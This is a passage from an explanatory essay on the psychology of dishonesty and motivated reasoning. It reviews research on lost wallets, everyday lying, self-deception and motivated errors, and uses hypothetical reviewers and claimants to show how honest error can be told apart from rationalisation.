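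The risk to Abeler's average is small. The 90 studies include one, with 304 subjects, by Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper with three others and who both deny fabricating data. Even if all 304 subjects had claimed the largest prize, leaving them out would lower the average score only from 0.234 to about 0.229. The matrix figures deserve more caution, because the retracted paper also used matrix puzzles and because Gerlach's corrections for selective publication lowered the 17% figure substantially.

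### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know they are being studied. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, avoided this by handing in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, post offices and police stations in 40 countries. A research assistant told the employee at the counter that he had found the wallet around the corner, said he was in a hurry, and left. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a grocery list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

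Employees emailed the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also put a larger sum in some wallets, and the rate rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger, $94.15. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, they got back more than 98% of the money.

Few people expected wallets with more money to be reported more often. A sample of 299 people predicted that Americans would report 73% of the empty wallets but only 55% of those with the most money. Academic economists did somewhat better, but most of them also failed to predict the rise. Cohn's team explains the result partly by concern for the owner, since people were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, and partly by people not wanting to see themselves as thieves. Survey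 respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

These results are reassuring about theft but harder to interpret as a rate of wrongdoing, because an employee who never emailed may have stolen the wallet, forgotten about it, or put it in a drawer for the owner to collect. Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, and some of that range may reflect communication habits. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one replication, which a team in China published in 2023. Emails were about as rare as in the original study, but the team recovered more wallets than that study would suggest. The team attributed the difference to China's more collectivist culture. Some of the original researchers disputed the team's analysis in a reply quoted in *A bizarre failure in the review process at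 PNAS* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

In *Randomized studies in China*, Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing. Instead of an email address, each had a code that opened the owner's page on WeChat, the messaging app most people there use. Employees reported 59.3% of these wallets, while Chinese employees in Cohn's study had reported only 7% of the wallets without money. The researchers warn against comparing the two figures directly, because the designs differed in other ways and some of the 660 wallets carried messages encouraging people to report them. Still, 7% is clearly not a usable estimate of how many Chinese employees are honest.

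As Scientific American points out, the study cannot show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Its subjects were employees at counters, who have name badges and colleagues, and whose job may include looking after lost property.

### Counting wrongs in ordinary life

Experiments measure what people do when researchers tempt them, but not how often people are tempted or give in on a normal day. Researchers have mostly had to ask people about that, and people can forget or hide things.

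Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, sent prompts to the phones of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Each prompt asked whether, in the past hour, they had committed, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 responses, 13.6% reported something immoral. That figure includes acts that other people committed, some of which respondents had only heard about, so the share of hours in which people thought they had done something immoral themselves is lower.

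Religious participants reported committing immoral acts about as often as others did, but they felt more guilt, embarrassment and disgust about them. How guilty someone feels is therefore a poor measure of how often they do wrong compared with other people. Participants who had done something good earlier in the day were also more likely than average to report doing something immoral later.

In *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues asked 77 students and 70 community members to keep diaries of every time they tried to mislead someone. The students recorded about two lies a day. The community members recorded about one a day, or roughly one for every five social interactions.

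"One or two lies a day" sounds like a description of a typical person, but it isn't. Serota et al. (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, yet 60% said they had told none, and 5% of the sample told almost half of all the lies. We can work out roughly what this implies:

| People | Lies told that day | Lies per person |
|---|---|---|
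| 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 350 | about 850 | about 2.4 |
| 50 | about 800 | about 16 |

Hardly any of the 1,000 people told close to the average number of lies. Six hundred told none, and the 50 who told the most averaged about ten times the overall figure. If those 50 stopped lying, the average would fall by almost half, even if the other 950 lied as much as before.

A one-day survey cannot show whether those 50 people always lie that much or did so only that day. *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence* (Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan, 2021) followed 632 people for 91 days and recorded 116,366 lies, about two per person per day. Stable differences between people accounted for about 58% of the variation and day-to-day changes for the other 42%, so a high count on one day can reflect either. According to HealthDay, three quarters of the participants consistently told between zero and two lies a day,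 about 6% averaged more than six, and the top 1% told more than 15. Serota and Levine (2014) found a similar divide between prolific liars and everyone else in Britain.

If we know nothing else about a person, the best starting guess is that she tells two lies a day or fewer, with perhaps a one in twenty chance that she tells many more. A few weeks of honest record-keeping would probably show which group she belongs to, but the average would not.

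### Wrongs that these counts miss

All the diaries count only wrongs that people recognise and are willing to write down. If the Sumerian lord had kept one, it might have included a lie to a business partner, but it would have left out the slaves. The housing official's diary would have left out the 51 wrong decisions that she never noticed. Die-roll experiments don't need a confession, but they count only one kind of wrong, which the researchers chose because people know when they are doing it.

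Serious wrongs are also too rare for these methods to measure. Hofmann's 13,240 responses cover at most 13,240 hours, or a little over two years of one person's waking life. If everyone did something terrible once every ten years, the study would most likely have recorded none of it. Yet one such act could do more harm than every white lie in the diaries. Researchers have to study grave errors such as wrongful convictions in other ways.

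It is also hard to tell how many people in these studies meant well, because someone who meant well and someone who didn't can give the same false report. Someone who reports a false four and knows it is wrong was not well-intentioned when she did it, however decent she is otherwise. But another person may think taking $10 from a research budget is harmless and therefore permissible, and a third may have persuaded himself of this because he wanted the money.

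The same problem affects the count of everyday lies, since almost 90% of the lies in the 91-day study were little white lies. A man who tells a friend he loved her play when he didn't probably thinks he is doing the right thing. Well-meaning people do wrong in this way hundreds of times a year if every lie is wrong, but most of those cases drop out of the count if kind lies are permissible.

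## How honest error and rationalisation arise

Someone who misreports a die roll in an experiment and sees nothing wrong with it may have misunderstood the rules or persuaded himself that misreporting was acceptable. The difference is easier to see in decisions that require more judgement than reporting a die roll.

Suppose Nora, a chemist, scores proposals for a research foundation. One comes from Paul, a rival who beat her to a result two years ago. His proposal deserves funding by the foundation's criteria, but Nora rejects it and believes she has judged it fairly.

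### Rejecting the proposal by honest error

Nora's evidence may be incomplete. Paul put his pilot data in an appendix that failed to upload, so his method looks untested. Any careful reviewer with the same evidence would have rejected his proposal, even though the decision was wrong judged by its results.

The reviewer may instead have the whole file and reason badly about it. If she watched a similar method fail spectacularly last month, she may overestimate how common failures are because they come easily to mind. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, describes several "cold" biases like this one, which need no motive. For example, people may think that far more English words begin with "r" than have it as their third letter, because it is easier to search memory by first letter. People also look more for evidence that confirms a hypothesis than for evidence against it, even when they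 hold the hypothesis only tentatively. Honest errors therefore need not be random, and a reviewer could make the same one for years. She can also judge well but make a mistake in carrying out the decision, such as typing a 2 instead of a 7.

Finally, a habit that usually works can lead to a mistake. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of someone who switches on the light on entering a room where a baby is asleep. In a commentary on the article, Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach say that the natural response is to admit having forgotten about the baby, not to invent a reason for waking it. Nora might similarly reject a proposal because it has no signed budget, forgetting that the foundation dropped this requirement in January.

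In each of these cases, she would have rejected the same proposal from a stranger.

### Rejecting the proposal by rationalising

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, define rationalisation as occurring when whatever made a person favour a conclusion also biases her search for reasons, and she ends up endorsing a justification that leaves this factor out. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She wants to keep it, and tells herself that he is a fool, that he has sold her wet papers, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen someone else get the wrong change, she would have thought it plainly wrong to keep it.

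Nora could reach her decision in a similar way:

1. She sees Paul's name and hopes that the proposal is weak.
2. She reads his methods twice, looking for faults, and skims his pilot data. She treats as serious a weakness that she would forgive in anyone else.
3. She notices that his sample is rather small, which is a respectable objection under the foundation's guidelines.
4. She writes that the sample is too small, and believes that this is why she rejected the proposal. Her account doesn't mention the rivalry.

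A reviewer can find faults in a good proposal without inventing them. Suppose a good proposal has ten features that a reviewer could question, each with an independent 10% chance of containing a real but minor fault. A reviewer who checks two of them will find a fault in 19% of good proposals, while one who keeps looking until she finds a fault or has checked all ten will find one in 65%.

Moore (2016), in *Always the hero to ourselves*, describes a search of this kind at Hewlett-Packard. The company's private detectives impersonated board members to get their phone records and find out which of them was leaking to the press. Senior officials kept asking the legal department whether this was lawful until they heard that it was not technically illegal. They then gave this answer more weight than the earlier, more tentative advice.

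Small biases can also add up, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis point out. If Nora scores Paul on ten criteria and her dislike of him takes half a point off each, no single score looks unfair. But his total might fall from 72 to 67, which would put him below a cut-off of 70.

People can change their criteria to suit their conclusion. In a study of college admissions by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner (2002), some applicants had high test scores and mediocre school records, and others had the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of subtle racial prejudice tended to rate applicants lower when they were black. They also tended to say that the black applicant's weaker credential was the more important one. It is defensible to give either credential more weight, but the applicant's race is no reason to change the weighting.

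Looking for faults on purpose is not always rationalising. If an ice cream manufacturers' group reports that eating lots of ice cream adds three years to life, readers have good reason to expect a flaw and look hard for it. Nora would have good reason to do the same if Paul had faked data before, but not just because he is her rival.

### How a motive affects reasoning

In the psychologist Ziva Kunda's influential account, motives can lead people to the conclusions they want by affecting which hypotheses they consider, what they remember, which rules of inference they use and how they evaluate evidence. But even a strongly motivated person may give up a favoured conclusion if she can't find a minimally plausible justification for it. Nora could talk herself into rejecting a good proposal whose sample was smallish, but she would find it harder if the proposal were outstanding by every criterion.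 This fits Butler's view that self-deceit flourishes in duties without fixed limits.

Mele describes an experiment that Kunda published in 1987. Kunda had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. It is therefore unlikely that the women doubted the article because heavy consumers in general knew more about caffeine. When another version of the article described only modest dangers, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

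The women may have read the threatening article more critically or less carefully. Either way, they would have protected their belief that they were healthy without deciding to.

### Whether self-deceivers know the truth

An older view models self-deception on deceiving someone else, so a self-deceiver must know the truth and set out to make herself believe the opposite. This creates two puzzles. Nora would have to believe both that Paul's proposal is good and that it isn't. She would also have to carry out a plan to fool herself while knowing the plan, which ought to make it fail.

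Mele thinks that ordinary self-deception involves neither a plan nor a hidden true belief. He gives four conditions that are jointly enough for a person to deceive herself in acquiring a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. Her motives bias how she treats the relevant evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has supports the opposite belief better.

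Nora can meet all four without intending to mislead herself. She might dismiss a colleague's praise of the proposal as politeness, or her attention might drift whenever she reaches the pilot data. Mele accepts that people can also deceive themselves on purpose, but such cases are very unlike the usual one. For example, a forgetful man could write in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing it to be false, so that he will believe it when he reads it weeks later.

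Some psychologists have tried to show that self-deceivers hold a hidden true belief. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. When people failed to identify their own voice, they still showed the skin response that normally accompanies recognising it. Mele replies that a skin response may not indicate a belief, and that another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances.

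George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked people to keep a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear. They then told some that tolerating it longer was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others the opposite. Moore reports that 71% shifted in the healthy direction on the second attempt, and that most people denied trying to. Mele grants that many were trying and that their denials were sincere, but sees no need to suppose that they also believed, at some hidden level, that they were trying.

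A more difficult objection is that motives bias people in some situations but not in very similar ones. Mele imagines Don, who deceives himself into thinking that a journal was wrong to reject his paper. Before submitting it, he had wanted just as much to believe that it was ready, but he kept revising for another week. If the bias were automatic, it should have happened then too, so perhaps Don somehow decides when to deceive himself. Mele answers that Don may have been much more anxious to avoid submitting a flawed paper than he later was to avoid misjudging the referees. This is plausible, and it suggests that people will rationalise more when they have little to lose by being wrong, as Nora has nothing to lose by wrongly rejecting Paul.

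The dispute affects what introspection could find. On the older view, Nora has a true belief and an intention that she might uncover, like the "implicit suspicion" that Butler attributed to self-deceivers. If Mele is right, she may have neither. She could notice that she dislikes Paul, but she would still have to work out whether her dislike had affected how she read his proposal.

### Intelligence and expertise

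Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that neither intelligence nor expertise protects people from rationalising. If they are right, Nora's scientific training does not protect her. Clever people may be better at spotting weak arguments, but they are also better at finding arguments for what they want to believe, and experts have more facts to choose from. A review by Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) found that people's bias towards their own side is largely independent of their intelligence. Dan Kahan found that, on several measures, people who rely more on explicit reasoning show more motivated reasoning.

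Moral philosophers are a good test because they reason about right and wrong for a living. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, 2015) gave moral dilemmas in different orders to professional philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers. The order has no bearing on what is right, but it affected the philosophers' judgements as much as everyone else's. When participants were then asked which general moral principles they accepted, philosophers were at least as likely as the others to endorse principles that would justify the judgements the order had influenced.

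The philosophers' training did not protect them, but it is unclear how much of their error was rationalisation. The initial shift looks like an honest error, since nobody has a stake in the order of the questions. They may then have chosen principles to look consistent, which would be rationalising, or they may have reasoned in good faith from a judgement they had no reason to distrust.

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) found that ethicists' behaviour matched their moral opinions no better than other professors' did. Schwitzgebel and Ellis conclude that ethicists and other professors seem to rationalise at about the same rate, but this goes beyond the evidence, because a professor who falls short of her own principles may be weak-willed and know it. These studies give little reason to think experts rationalise less than other people, and only slight reason to think they rationalise more.

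### Whether rationalising can be useful

Cushman argues that rationalising is useful on average. He uses the word for constructing, after an act, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational, and then adopting them. He thinks this is useful because people act partly from instinct, habit and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped to be useful. He accepts that rationalising would compound people's mistakes if they acted only from sound reasoning or error. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake, without knowing that some snakes are venomous, may conclude that snakes are dangerous. She didn't believe this when she recoiled, so it is a false explanation of what she did, but the belief itself is true and will help her in future.

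Cushman compares this to a standard form of statistical inference:

P(beliefs, desires | act) ∝ P(act | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

An act is evidence for a set of beliefs and desires to the extent that they would have made the act likely, but this has to be weighed against how plausible they were to begin with. The belief that snakes shoot crossbows would explain recoiling from a snake just as well as the belief that snakes bite does, but it is far less plausible.

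A similar calculation shows when Nora could learn from her own reactions. Suppose half of all proposals are flawed, and before she can say why, she feels reluctant about 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. A proposal she feels reluctant about then has an 80% chance of being flawed, so it makes sense to look for the flaw. But suppose she feels reluctant about 90% of Paul's flawed proposals and 90% of his sound ones. Her reluctance is then no evidence of a flaw, and the chance stays at 50%. If she treats it like her usual reluctance, she will wrongly put the chance at 80%.

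Several commentators doubt that Cushman's account covers the cases of rationalisation people usually have in mind. Ellis and Schwitzgebel reply that Dana justifies keeping the money before she walks away with it, and that she might have given it back if she had found no excuse. Her wish for the money also contains no useful information about whether she may keep it. Jason D'Cruz suggests distinguishing rationalising that extracts information from rationalising that distorts reality, and says that only evidence can show whether the benefits outweigh the harm. Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle note that, if Cushman is right, people who rationalise more should make better plans. They find surprisingly little evidence in Cushman's article about when these benefits occur.

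Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think people rationalise mainly to protect their reputations. They cite experiments in which people were less likely to rationalise acts they had performed in private. In another study, having to justify a choice made people in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and made Americans less likely to, in line with each culture's values. If they are right, Nora's justification will depend on what the foundation would accept, and she may not look for one if nobody asks.

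### How strong the evidence is

Cushman writes that people "rationalize all the time" and sometimes make gross errors as a result. Tom Stafford, another commentator, accepts that rationalisation exists but thinks Cushman exaggerates the evidence for it, which he says is much weaker than people suppose. In one of Cushman's main examples, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, and people then changed their ratings by about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. In two classic experiments from the 1950s, the shifts were about 11% and 13%.

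Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer argue that rationalisation is rare and confined to choices between similar options. In one of their studies, 81% of participants said it would be wrong to push someone to his death to save five others, and nearly half of these explained that he had no part in the situation. In a second study, where the person had tried to kill the five, only 27% said pushing him would be wrong. So the reason people gave seems to have guided their judgement. This is good evidence that people can reason about morality, but the participants had nothing to gain from either answer, so they had little motive to rationalise.

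Small shifts can still matter when a decision is close. If Nora's dislike takes one point out of 100 off Paul's score, it will change her decision only when he would otherwise have cleared the cut-off by less than a point. That might happen with 3% of his proposals. The housing official may face more close calls when she judges whether applicants made reasonable efforts. Experiments on holiday ratings can't establish how much a real rivalry would affect a reviewer, and the effect could be much larger than 1%.

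### Mixed cases

Negligence can be either honest error or rationalisation. Suppose Nora skips Paul's appendix, which would have answered her objection. If she skips everyone's appendices because she reads too fast, this is an honest error, though she may well be to blame for it. If she reads strangers' appendices and skips only Paul's, her dislike of him probably explains the carelessness. The housing official's case is less clear-cut. She only wants to go home, but refusals are quicker to write up, so she has an interest in refusing.

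Now suppose Nora suspects that the appendix would answer her objection and leaves it unread for that reason, which is wilful ignorance. Moore describes research by Ehrich and Irwin (2005) in which shoppers who care about how companies make their products ask for too little ethical information about the products they want, which lets them buy without facing unpleasant details. Nora's conclusion may fit all the evidence she has read, and so fail Mele's fourth condition. But Mele does not think this condition is necessary, because people can deceive themselves by gathering evidence selectively. Nora's error belongs with rationalisation because her interest in the result causes it. If she also knows that it is wrong to leave the appendix unread, she is no longer well-intentioned.

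A person can also reach a true conclusion for a bad reason. Suppose Paul's proposal really was poor, but Nora rejected it because she disliked him. She still rationalised, and was right only by luck, like the housing official in her 50 correct but rationalised decisions. If Nora later finds a fatal error in Paul's chemistry and this becomes her reason, her belief is no longer a rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call this change "basis shifting".

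An old rationalisation can also lead to an honest mistake. In another of their examples, Dana later sees a man keep extra change in a café. She reasons that it was all right for her to keep hers, so it must be all right for him. She has no stake in his case, and her inference is reasonable given what she believes, but it depends on her earlier rationalisation.

### The cause of the judgement

Whether a judgement is a rationalisation depends on its cause. The quality of the reasoning does not distinguish rationalisation from honest judgement, because honest reviewers make terrible mistakes and rationalisers sometimes find excellent arguments. Sincerity does not distinguish them either. Schwitzgebel and Ellis exclude deliberate lies from their definition of rationalisation, so anyone who rationalises accepts her own justification, at least for the moment.

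They suggest two questions for diagnosing rationalisation. If Nora had not noticed the small sample, would she have been just as confident that the proposal was poor? If she had not disliked Paul, would she still have thought the small sample a good enough reason to reject it? A yes to the first and a no to the second suggest that she rationalised. These questions are not a strict test, because a rationaliser may give up her conclusion when she can't find an excuse for it, or may find an argument that would have convinced her anyway. Rationalising is also a matter of degree, since a motive may only make someone slightly more confident than she should be.

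Two reviewers could write the same sentence about Paul's sample and believe it equally. One might have misremembered the minimum size, while the other wanted him to fail. To tell them apart, we would need to know what each would have written about the same proposal from a stranger.

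## Telling honest error from rationalisation by the pattern of mistakes

Nora cannot read Paul's proposal again without knowing who wrote it, but the foundation can find out how she treats rivals' proposals in general. Honest errors are not caused by the benefit they bring to the person who makes them. Her errors were therefore probably honest if they remain when she has nothing to gain from them, and probably caused by her interest in the result if they disappear.

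Suppose Nora reviews 100 good proposals for a foundation, half by rivals and half by strangers, and wrongly rejects 12 of the rivals' and 5 of the strangers'. The difference could come from spite, or from her rivals using newer methods that she honestly finds harder to assess. So the foundation sends her 100 similar proposals without names. If she still rejects 12 of the rivals', the methods are the more likely cause. If she rejects only 5 of the rivals', then about 7 of the earlier 12 errors depended on her knowing whose proposals they were.

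The same approach could separate tiredness from the wish to go home in the housing official's Friday refusals. On randomly chosen Fridays, her office could give her a one-page approval form that is as quick to fill in as a refusal. She would be just as tired on those Fridays, but refusing would no longer save her time. If she then wrongly refused fewer people, the wish to go home had been causing some of her errors.

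### Counting errors in both directions

Often nobody can remove the benefit an agent gets from its mistakes, and we have only a record of them. Suppose Tom, a salesman, fills in his own expense claims and believes they are correct. An auditor finds 40 errors, 30 in his favour and 10 against him. If honest errors are equally likely to go either way, and motivated errors always favour him, then the 10 errors against him are all honest and about 10 of those in his favour are too, which leaves about 20 motivated errors.

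If *A* errors go against the agent and a share *q* of honest errors favours him, the number of honest errors is *A* / (1 − *q*). This number depends heavily on *q*, which the auditor cannot observe.

| Share of honest errors that favour Tom | Honest errors | Motivated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13 | 27 |
| 40% | 17 | 23 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 25 | 15 |
| 75% | 40 | 0 |

The share of Tom's honest errors that favour him could easily differ from half. If he keeps losing receipts, most of them will cost him money. If the form adds sales tax to prices that already include it, most will leave him overpaid, even if he hasn't rationalised at all.

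The mix of cases can also skew honest errors. Suppose 700 of the housing official's 1,000 applicants qualified, so she had 700 chances to refuse someone wrongly and only 300 to approve someone wrongly. If her 60 wrong decisions were 40 refusals and 20 approvals, she wrongly refused 5.7% of those who qualified and wrongly approved 6.7% of those who didn't. The surplus of refusals is then no sign of bias, although assuming that honest errors split evenly would again lead us to count 20 of the refusals as motivated.

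The small number of errors makes the estimate even rougher. If all 40 of Tom's errors were honest and equally likely to go either way, the chance of 30 or more favouring him would be about one in 900. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the imbalance, but the estimate of 20 honest errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 32. If the auditor had found only four errors, three in Tom's favour would be very weak evidence of rationalisation, because a set of four honest errors would include at least three in his favour 31% of the time.

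Even if the assumptions hold exactly, the auditor cannot tell from the direction of the errors which 10 of the 30 in Tom's favour are honest. An accusation over any one of them would have a one in three chance of being false. The auditor also has to assume that the 10 errors against Tom are honest, though a man anxious not to overclaim might talk himself out of money he was owed.

Errors can also begin honestly and survive for a selfish reason. Suppose Tom makes 60 honest slips, half in his favour and half against. When a claim looks too low, he rechecks his receipts, and he corrects 20 slips that would have cost him money. When a claim looks too high, he sends it in without checking. The auditor will again find 30 errors in his favour and 10 against.

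Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, found something like this selective checking. They used a logic puzzle in which people must pick the cards that could prove a rule false, but many look for confirmation instead. Participants did far better when the rule implied that they would die early, because they wanted to reject it. A motive can therefore make people more accurate, so a low error count does not rule out such a motive.

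### Errors that disappear when only charity benefits

Exley and Kessler (2019), in *Motivated Errors*, ran the test in experiments with more than 4,200 people recruited online. In their simplest experiment, participants chose repeatedly between money for themselves and a donation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. The donation appeared as a short list of amounts to add up, such as 55 + 55 + 55 + 55 cents. Sometimes the list also had "+ 0" at the end. This didn't change the total, but it made people 6 percentage points less likely to choose the donation, from a baseline of 58%.

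To keep the choices close, the researchers had first asked each participant how much money for themselves they valued as much as a 150-cent donation, then offered them roughly that amount. Other participants chose between the same lists and a plain 150-cent donation to the same charity, so they had nothing to gain either way. The extra zero made no significant difference to their choices, or to choices where both options paid the participant. In a separate test, 100 people added up similar lists and got at least 98% right, with or without the zero.

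The second experiment divided the donation among several of the charity's state chapters, and sometimes the list included an extra chapter that would receive nothing. Participants already knew that any chapter not listed would get nothing. The third experiment tested *anchoring*, the tendency of judgements to shift towards an irrelevant number, by describing a 200-cent donation in ways that mentioned 400 cents. In another version, participants had to add up the 200 cents themselves. The table shows the change in the share of people choosing the donation, in percentage points.

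| Change in how the donation was described | Own money or charity | Charity either way |
|---|---|---|
| Extra zero in the list | −6 | +1 |
| Extra chapter that receives nothing | −9 | −4 |
| "The smaller of 400 and 200" instead of 200 | −11 | 0 |
| "400 − 200" instead of 200 | −10 | +1 |
| "50 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 0" instead of 200 | −20 | −5 |

Some of these errors are partly honest. Naming a chapter that received nothing discouraged people even when they had nothing to gain, so about 4 of the 9 points look like ordinary confusion and the other 5 look like the effect of self-interest. Someone who saw only the middle column could have mistaken the whole effect for a standard cognitive bias.

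One weakness of this comparison is that removing the personal benefit also made the choice easier, since comparing two donations to the same charity is easier than weighing your own money against a donation. People may make fewer mistakes with easier choices. The researchers checked this in the second experiment by having the alternative payment go to a different charity. Participants then had to compare two recipients but still gained nothing themselves, and the effect was only 1 point and not statistically significant. This is good evidence against this explanation, though they ran the check in only one of the three experiments.

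The number of people making motivated errors is harder to estimate. Half of the participants with their own money at stake chose a donation at least once and then turned down the same donation with a zero added, but so did 26% of those with nothing to gain. The 24-point difference may overstate how many people had a selfish bias, because the researchers deliberately made the choices close, and people who are nearly indifferent sometimes waver at random. But random wavering would not lower the average, so the 6-point drop is better evidence of a selfish bias than the count of people.

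The usual remedies for honest mistakes did not help much. People were no less affected by the zero later in the experiment than at the start. When participants could choose how many of the amounts to uncover, they uncovered all of them in only 44% of the main decisions, but the zero still put them off when they had done so. Displaying the total on the screen reduced the effect to 3 points. Exley and Kessler say the effect disappeared only when people had to type in the correct total before choosing. That version still produced a drop of 2 points, which was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether typing the total worked much better than displaying it.

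These people may not have fooled themselves. Exley and Kessler doubt that anyone believed the smaller of 400 and 200 was less than 200, and suggest that participants may have wanted to look confused to others. If so, their errors are motivated but aren't rationalisations in the sense used so far, because a rationaliser accepts her own justification. The pattern of errors is evidence that an interest influenced the answers, but it doesn't show whether people believed them.

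### Later versions and the re-analysis

The researchers later changed the second experiment to test *correlation neglect*, which is treating repeated information as if it were independent. For example, a reader who finds the same claim in two newspapers may count it twice, even though both took it from the same press release. In Exley and Kessler's 2022 version, which had 5,432 participants, selfish motives sometimes increased correlation neglect and anchoring and sometimes reduced them. This fits the idea that people make an error when it helps them and avoid it when it would work against them. In the published version (2024), Exley and Kessler interpret the results as people using the possibility of an honest mistake to justify what they do.

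Bolte and Fan (2024) also studied correlation neglect in *Motivated mislearning*. They gave people possibly redundant information either about their own score on an IQ test or about something that did not reflect on them. If people want to think well of themselves, they should be slower to dismiss repeated good news about their score as redundant than repeated bad news, and should show no such difference on the neutral subject. Participants' judgements of redundancy supported this prediction.

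Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024), in *A Comment on "Motivated Errors" by Exley and Kessler (2024)*, re-ran the original code on the original data and exactly reproduced every result in the article and its online appendices. They could not thoroughly check whether the findings would hold under other reasonable analyses, because essential data on individual participants were missing. They also found the code poorly annotated and some variable names ambiguous. Their work makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not repeat the experiments with new participants.

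### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their interests by avoiding evidence, as Nora would if she left Paul's appendix unread. The canonical example, according to Exley and Kessler, is an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007). The paper's title refers to "moral wiggle room", meaning scope to act selfishly without having to see oneself as unfair.

In the basic version, a participant could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, participants chose between the same $6 and $5 for themselves but did not know what the stranger would get. Half the time the stranger's amounts were the same as before, and half the time they were swapped, so that taking $6 gave the stranger $5. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but more than four in ten did not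 click. When the amounts were the original ones, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split.

Only a few dozen people took part in these two versions, but later research supports the result. *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combined experiments of this kind with 6,531 participants in total. In these experiments, 40% of people avoided the information, and people acted altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when they were simply told.

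People who don't click aren't necessarily wilfully ignorant. They may be in a hurry, may not have understood the button, or may care so little about the stranger that the answer would make no difference. The test is again whether people still skip the information when it could not embarrass them. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* later added controls of this sort in experiments with thousands of people. Concern for their image led some people to avoid information, but it mattered substantially less than earlier work might have suggested. So the 40% is better read as an upper bound on how many people avoid the truth to protect their image.

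### When unequal treatment is reasonable

The most important objection to the symmetry test is that people can have good reasons to treat evidence unequally. Suppose Nora thinks 80% of strangers' proposals like this one are sound, but only 50% of Paul's, because his laboratory has had to withdraw two papers. She then reads pilot data that are twice as likely to come from a sound proposal as from an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, which says how much evidence should change a belief, she should now be 89% confident in a stranger's proposal and 67% confident in Paul's. If she recommends only proposals she is at least 80% sure of, she will recommend the stranger's and reject Paul's for reasons unrelated to their rivalry.

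A biased reviewer could end up in the same place. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, models motivated reasoning by adding one term to Bayes' rule:

belief after the evidence ∝ belief before × strength of the evidence × *M*^φ

Here *M* is larger for conclusions the person finds attractive, and φ is how susceptible she is to such motives. If φ is zero, she follows Bayes' rule. Suppose Nora trusts Paul's laboratory as much as any other, but her rivalry with him shifts her judgement as much as four-to-one evidence against him would. She again ends up 67% confident. Anyone who sees only her final judgement cannot tell whether it came from a low opinion of his laboratory or from her rivalry. Removing the names from the proposals would not settle this, because it would prevent both the withdrawn papers and the rivalry from affecting her judgement.

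This is an old problem. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reports that some theorists thought the dispute could not be resolved, at least in research on how people explain events, because researchers could produce both kinds of explanation for any study. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, still regard this problem as the main reason debates about political bias are so hard to settle.

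Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?*, compared people's political beliefs after new information with the beliefs that an unbiased user of Bayes' rule would have reached. More analytic thinkers tended to end up closer to this benchmark, and the study found little evidence that they strayed further from it in their own party's direction. This counts against Dan Kahan's finding of the opposite pattern, and suggests that some of what looked like clever rationalising was people relying on what they already believed.

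The objection is weaker than it appears. It does not apply to the extra zero, because no belief about the world could make adding zero to a donation reduce it. Motives can also produce prior beliefs. Nora, for example, might have a low opinion of Paul's laboratory only because she seized on every rumour about a rival.

### Messages that carry no evidence

Thaler designed an experiment to meet the objection by making prior beliefs irrelevant. Suppose a participant has to estimate how much crime changed in the United States under President Obama, giving the figure she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. She then gets a message saying that the true figure is higher or lower than her estimate. The message comes from either True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is that the source was True News.

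She thinks there is a 50% chance that the true figure is higher than her estimate, so there is a 50% chance that True News would send "higher". Fake News sends "higher" only when the true figure is lower, so it also has a 50% chance of sending it. The message therefore gives her no evidence about which source sent it, whatever she believed beforehand, because her estimate already reflects those beliefs. If she trusts "higher" more than "lower", she isn't following Bayes' rule.

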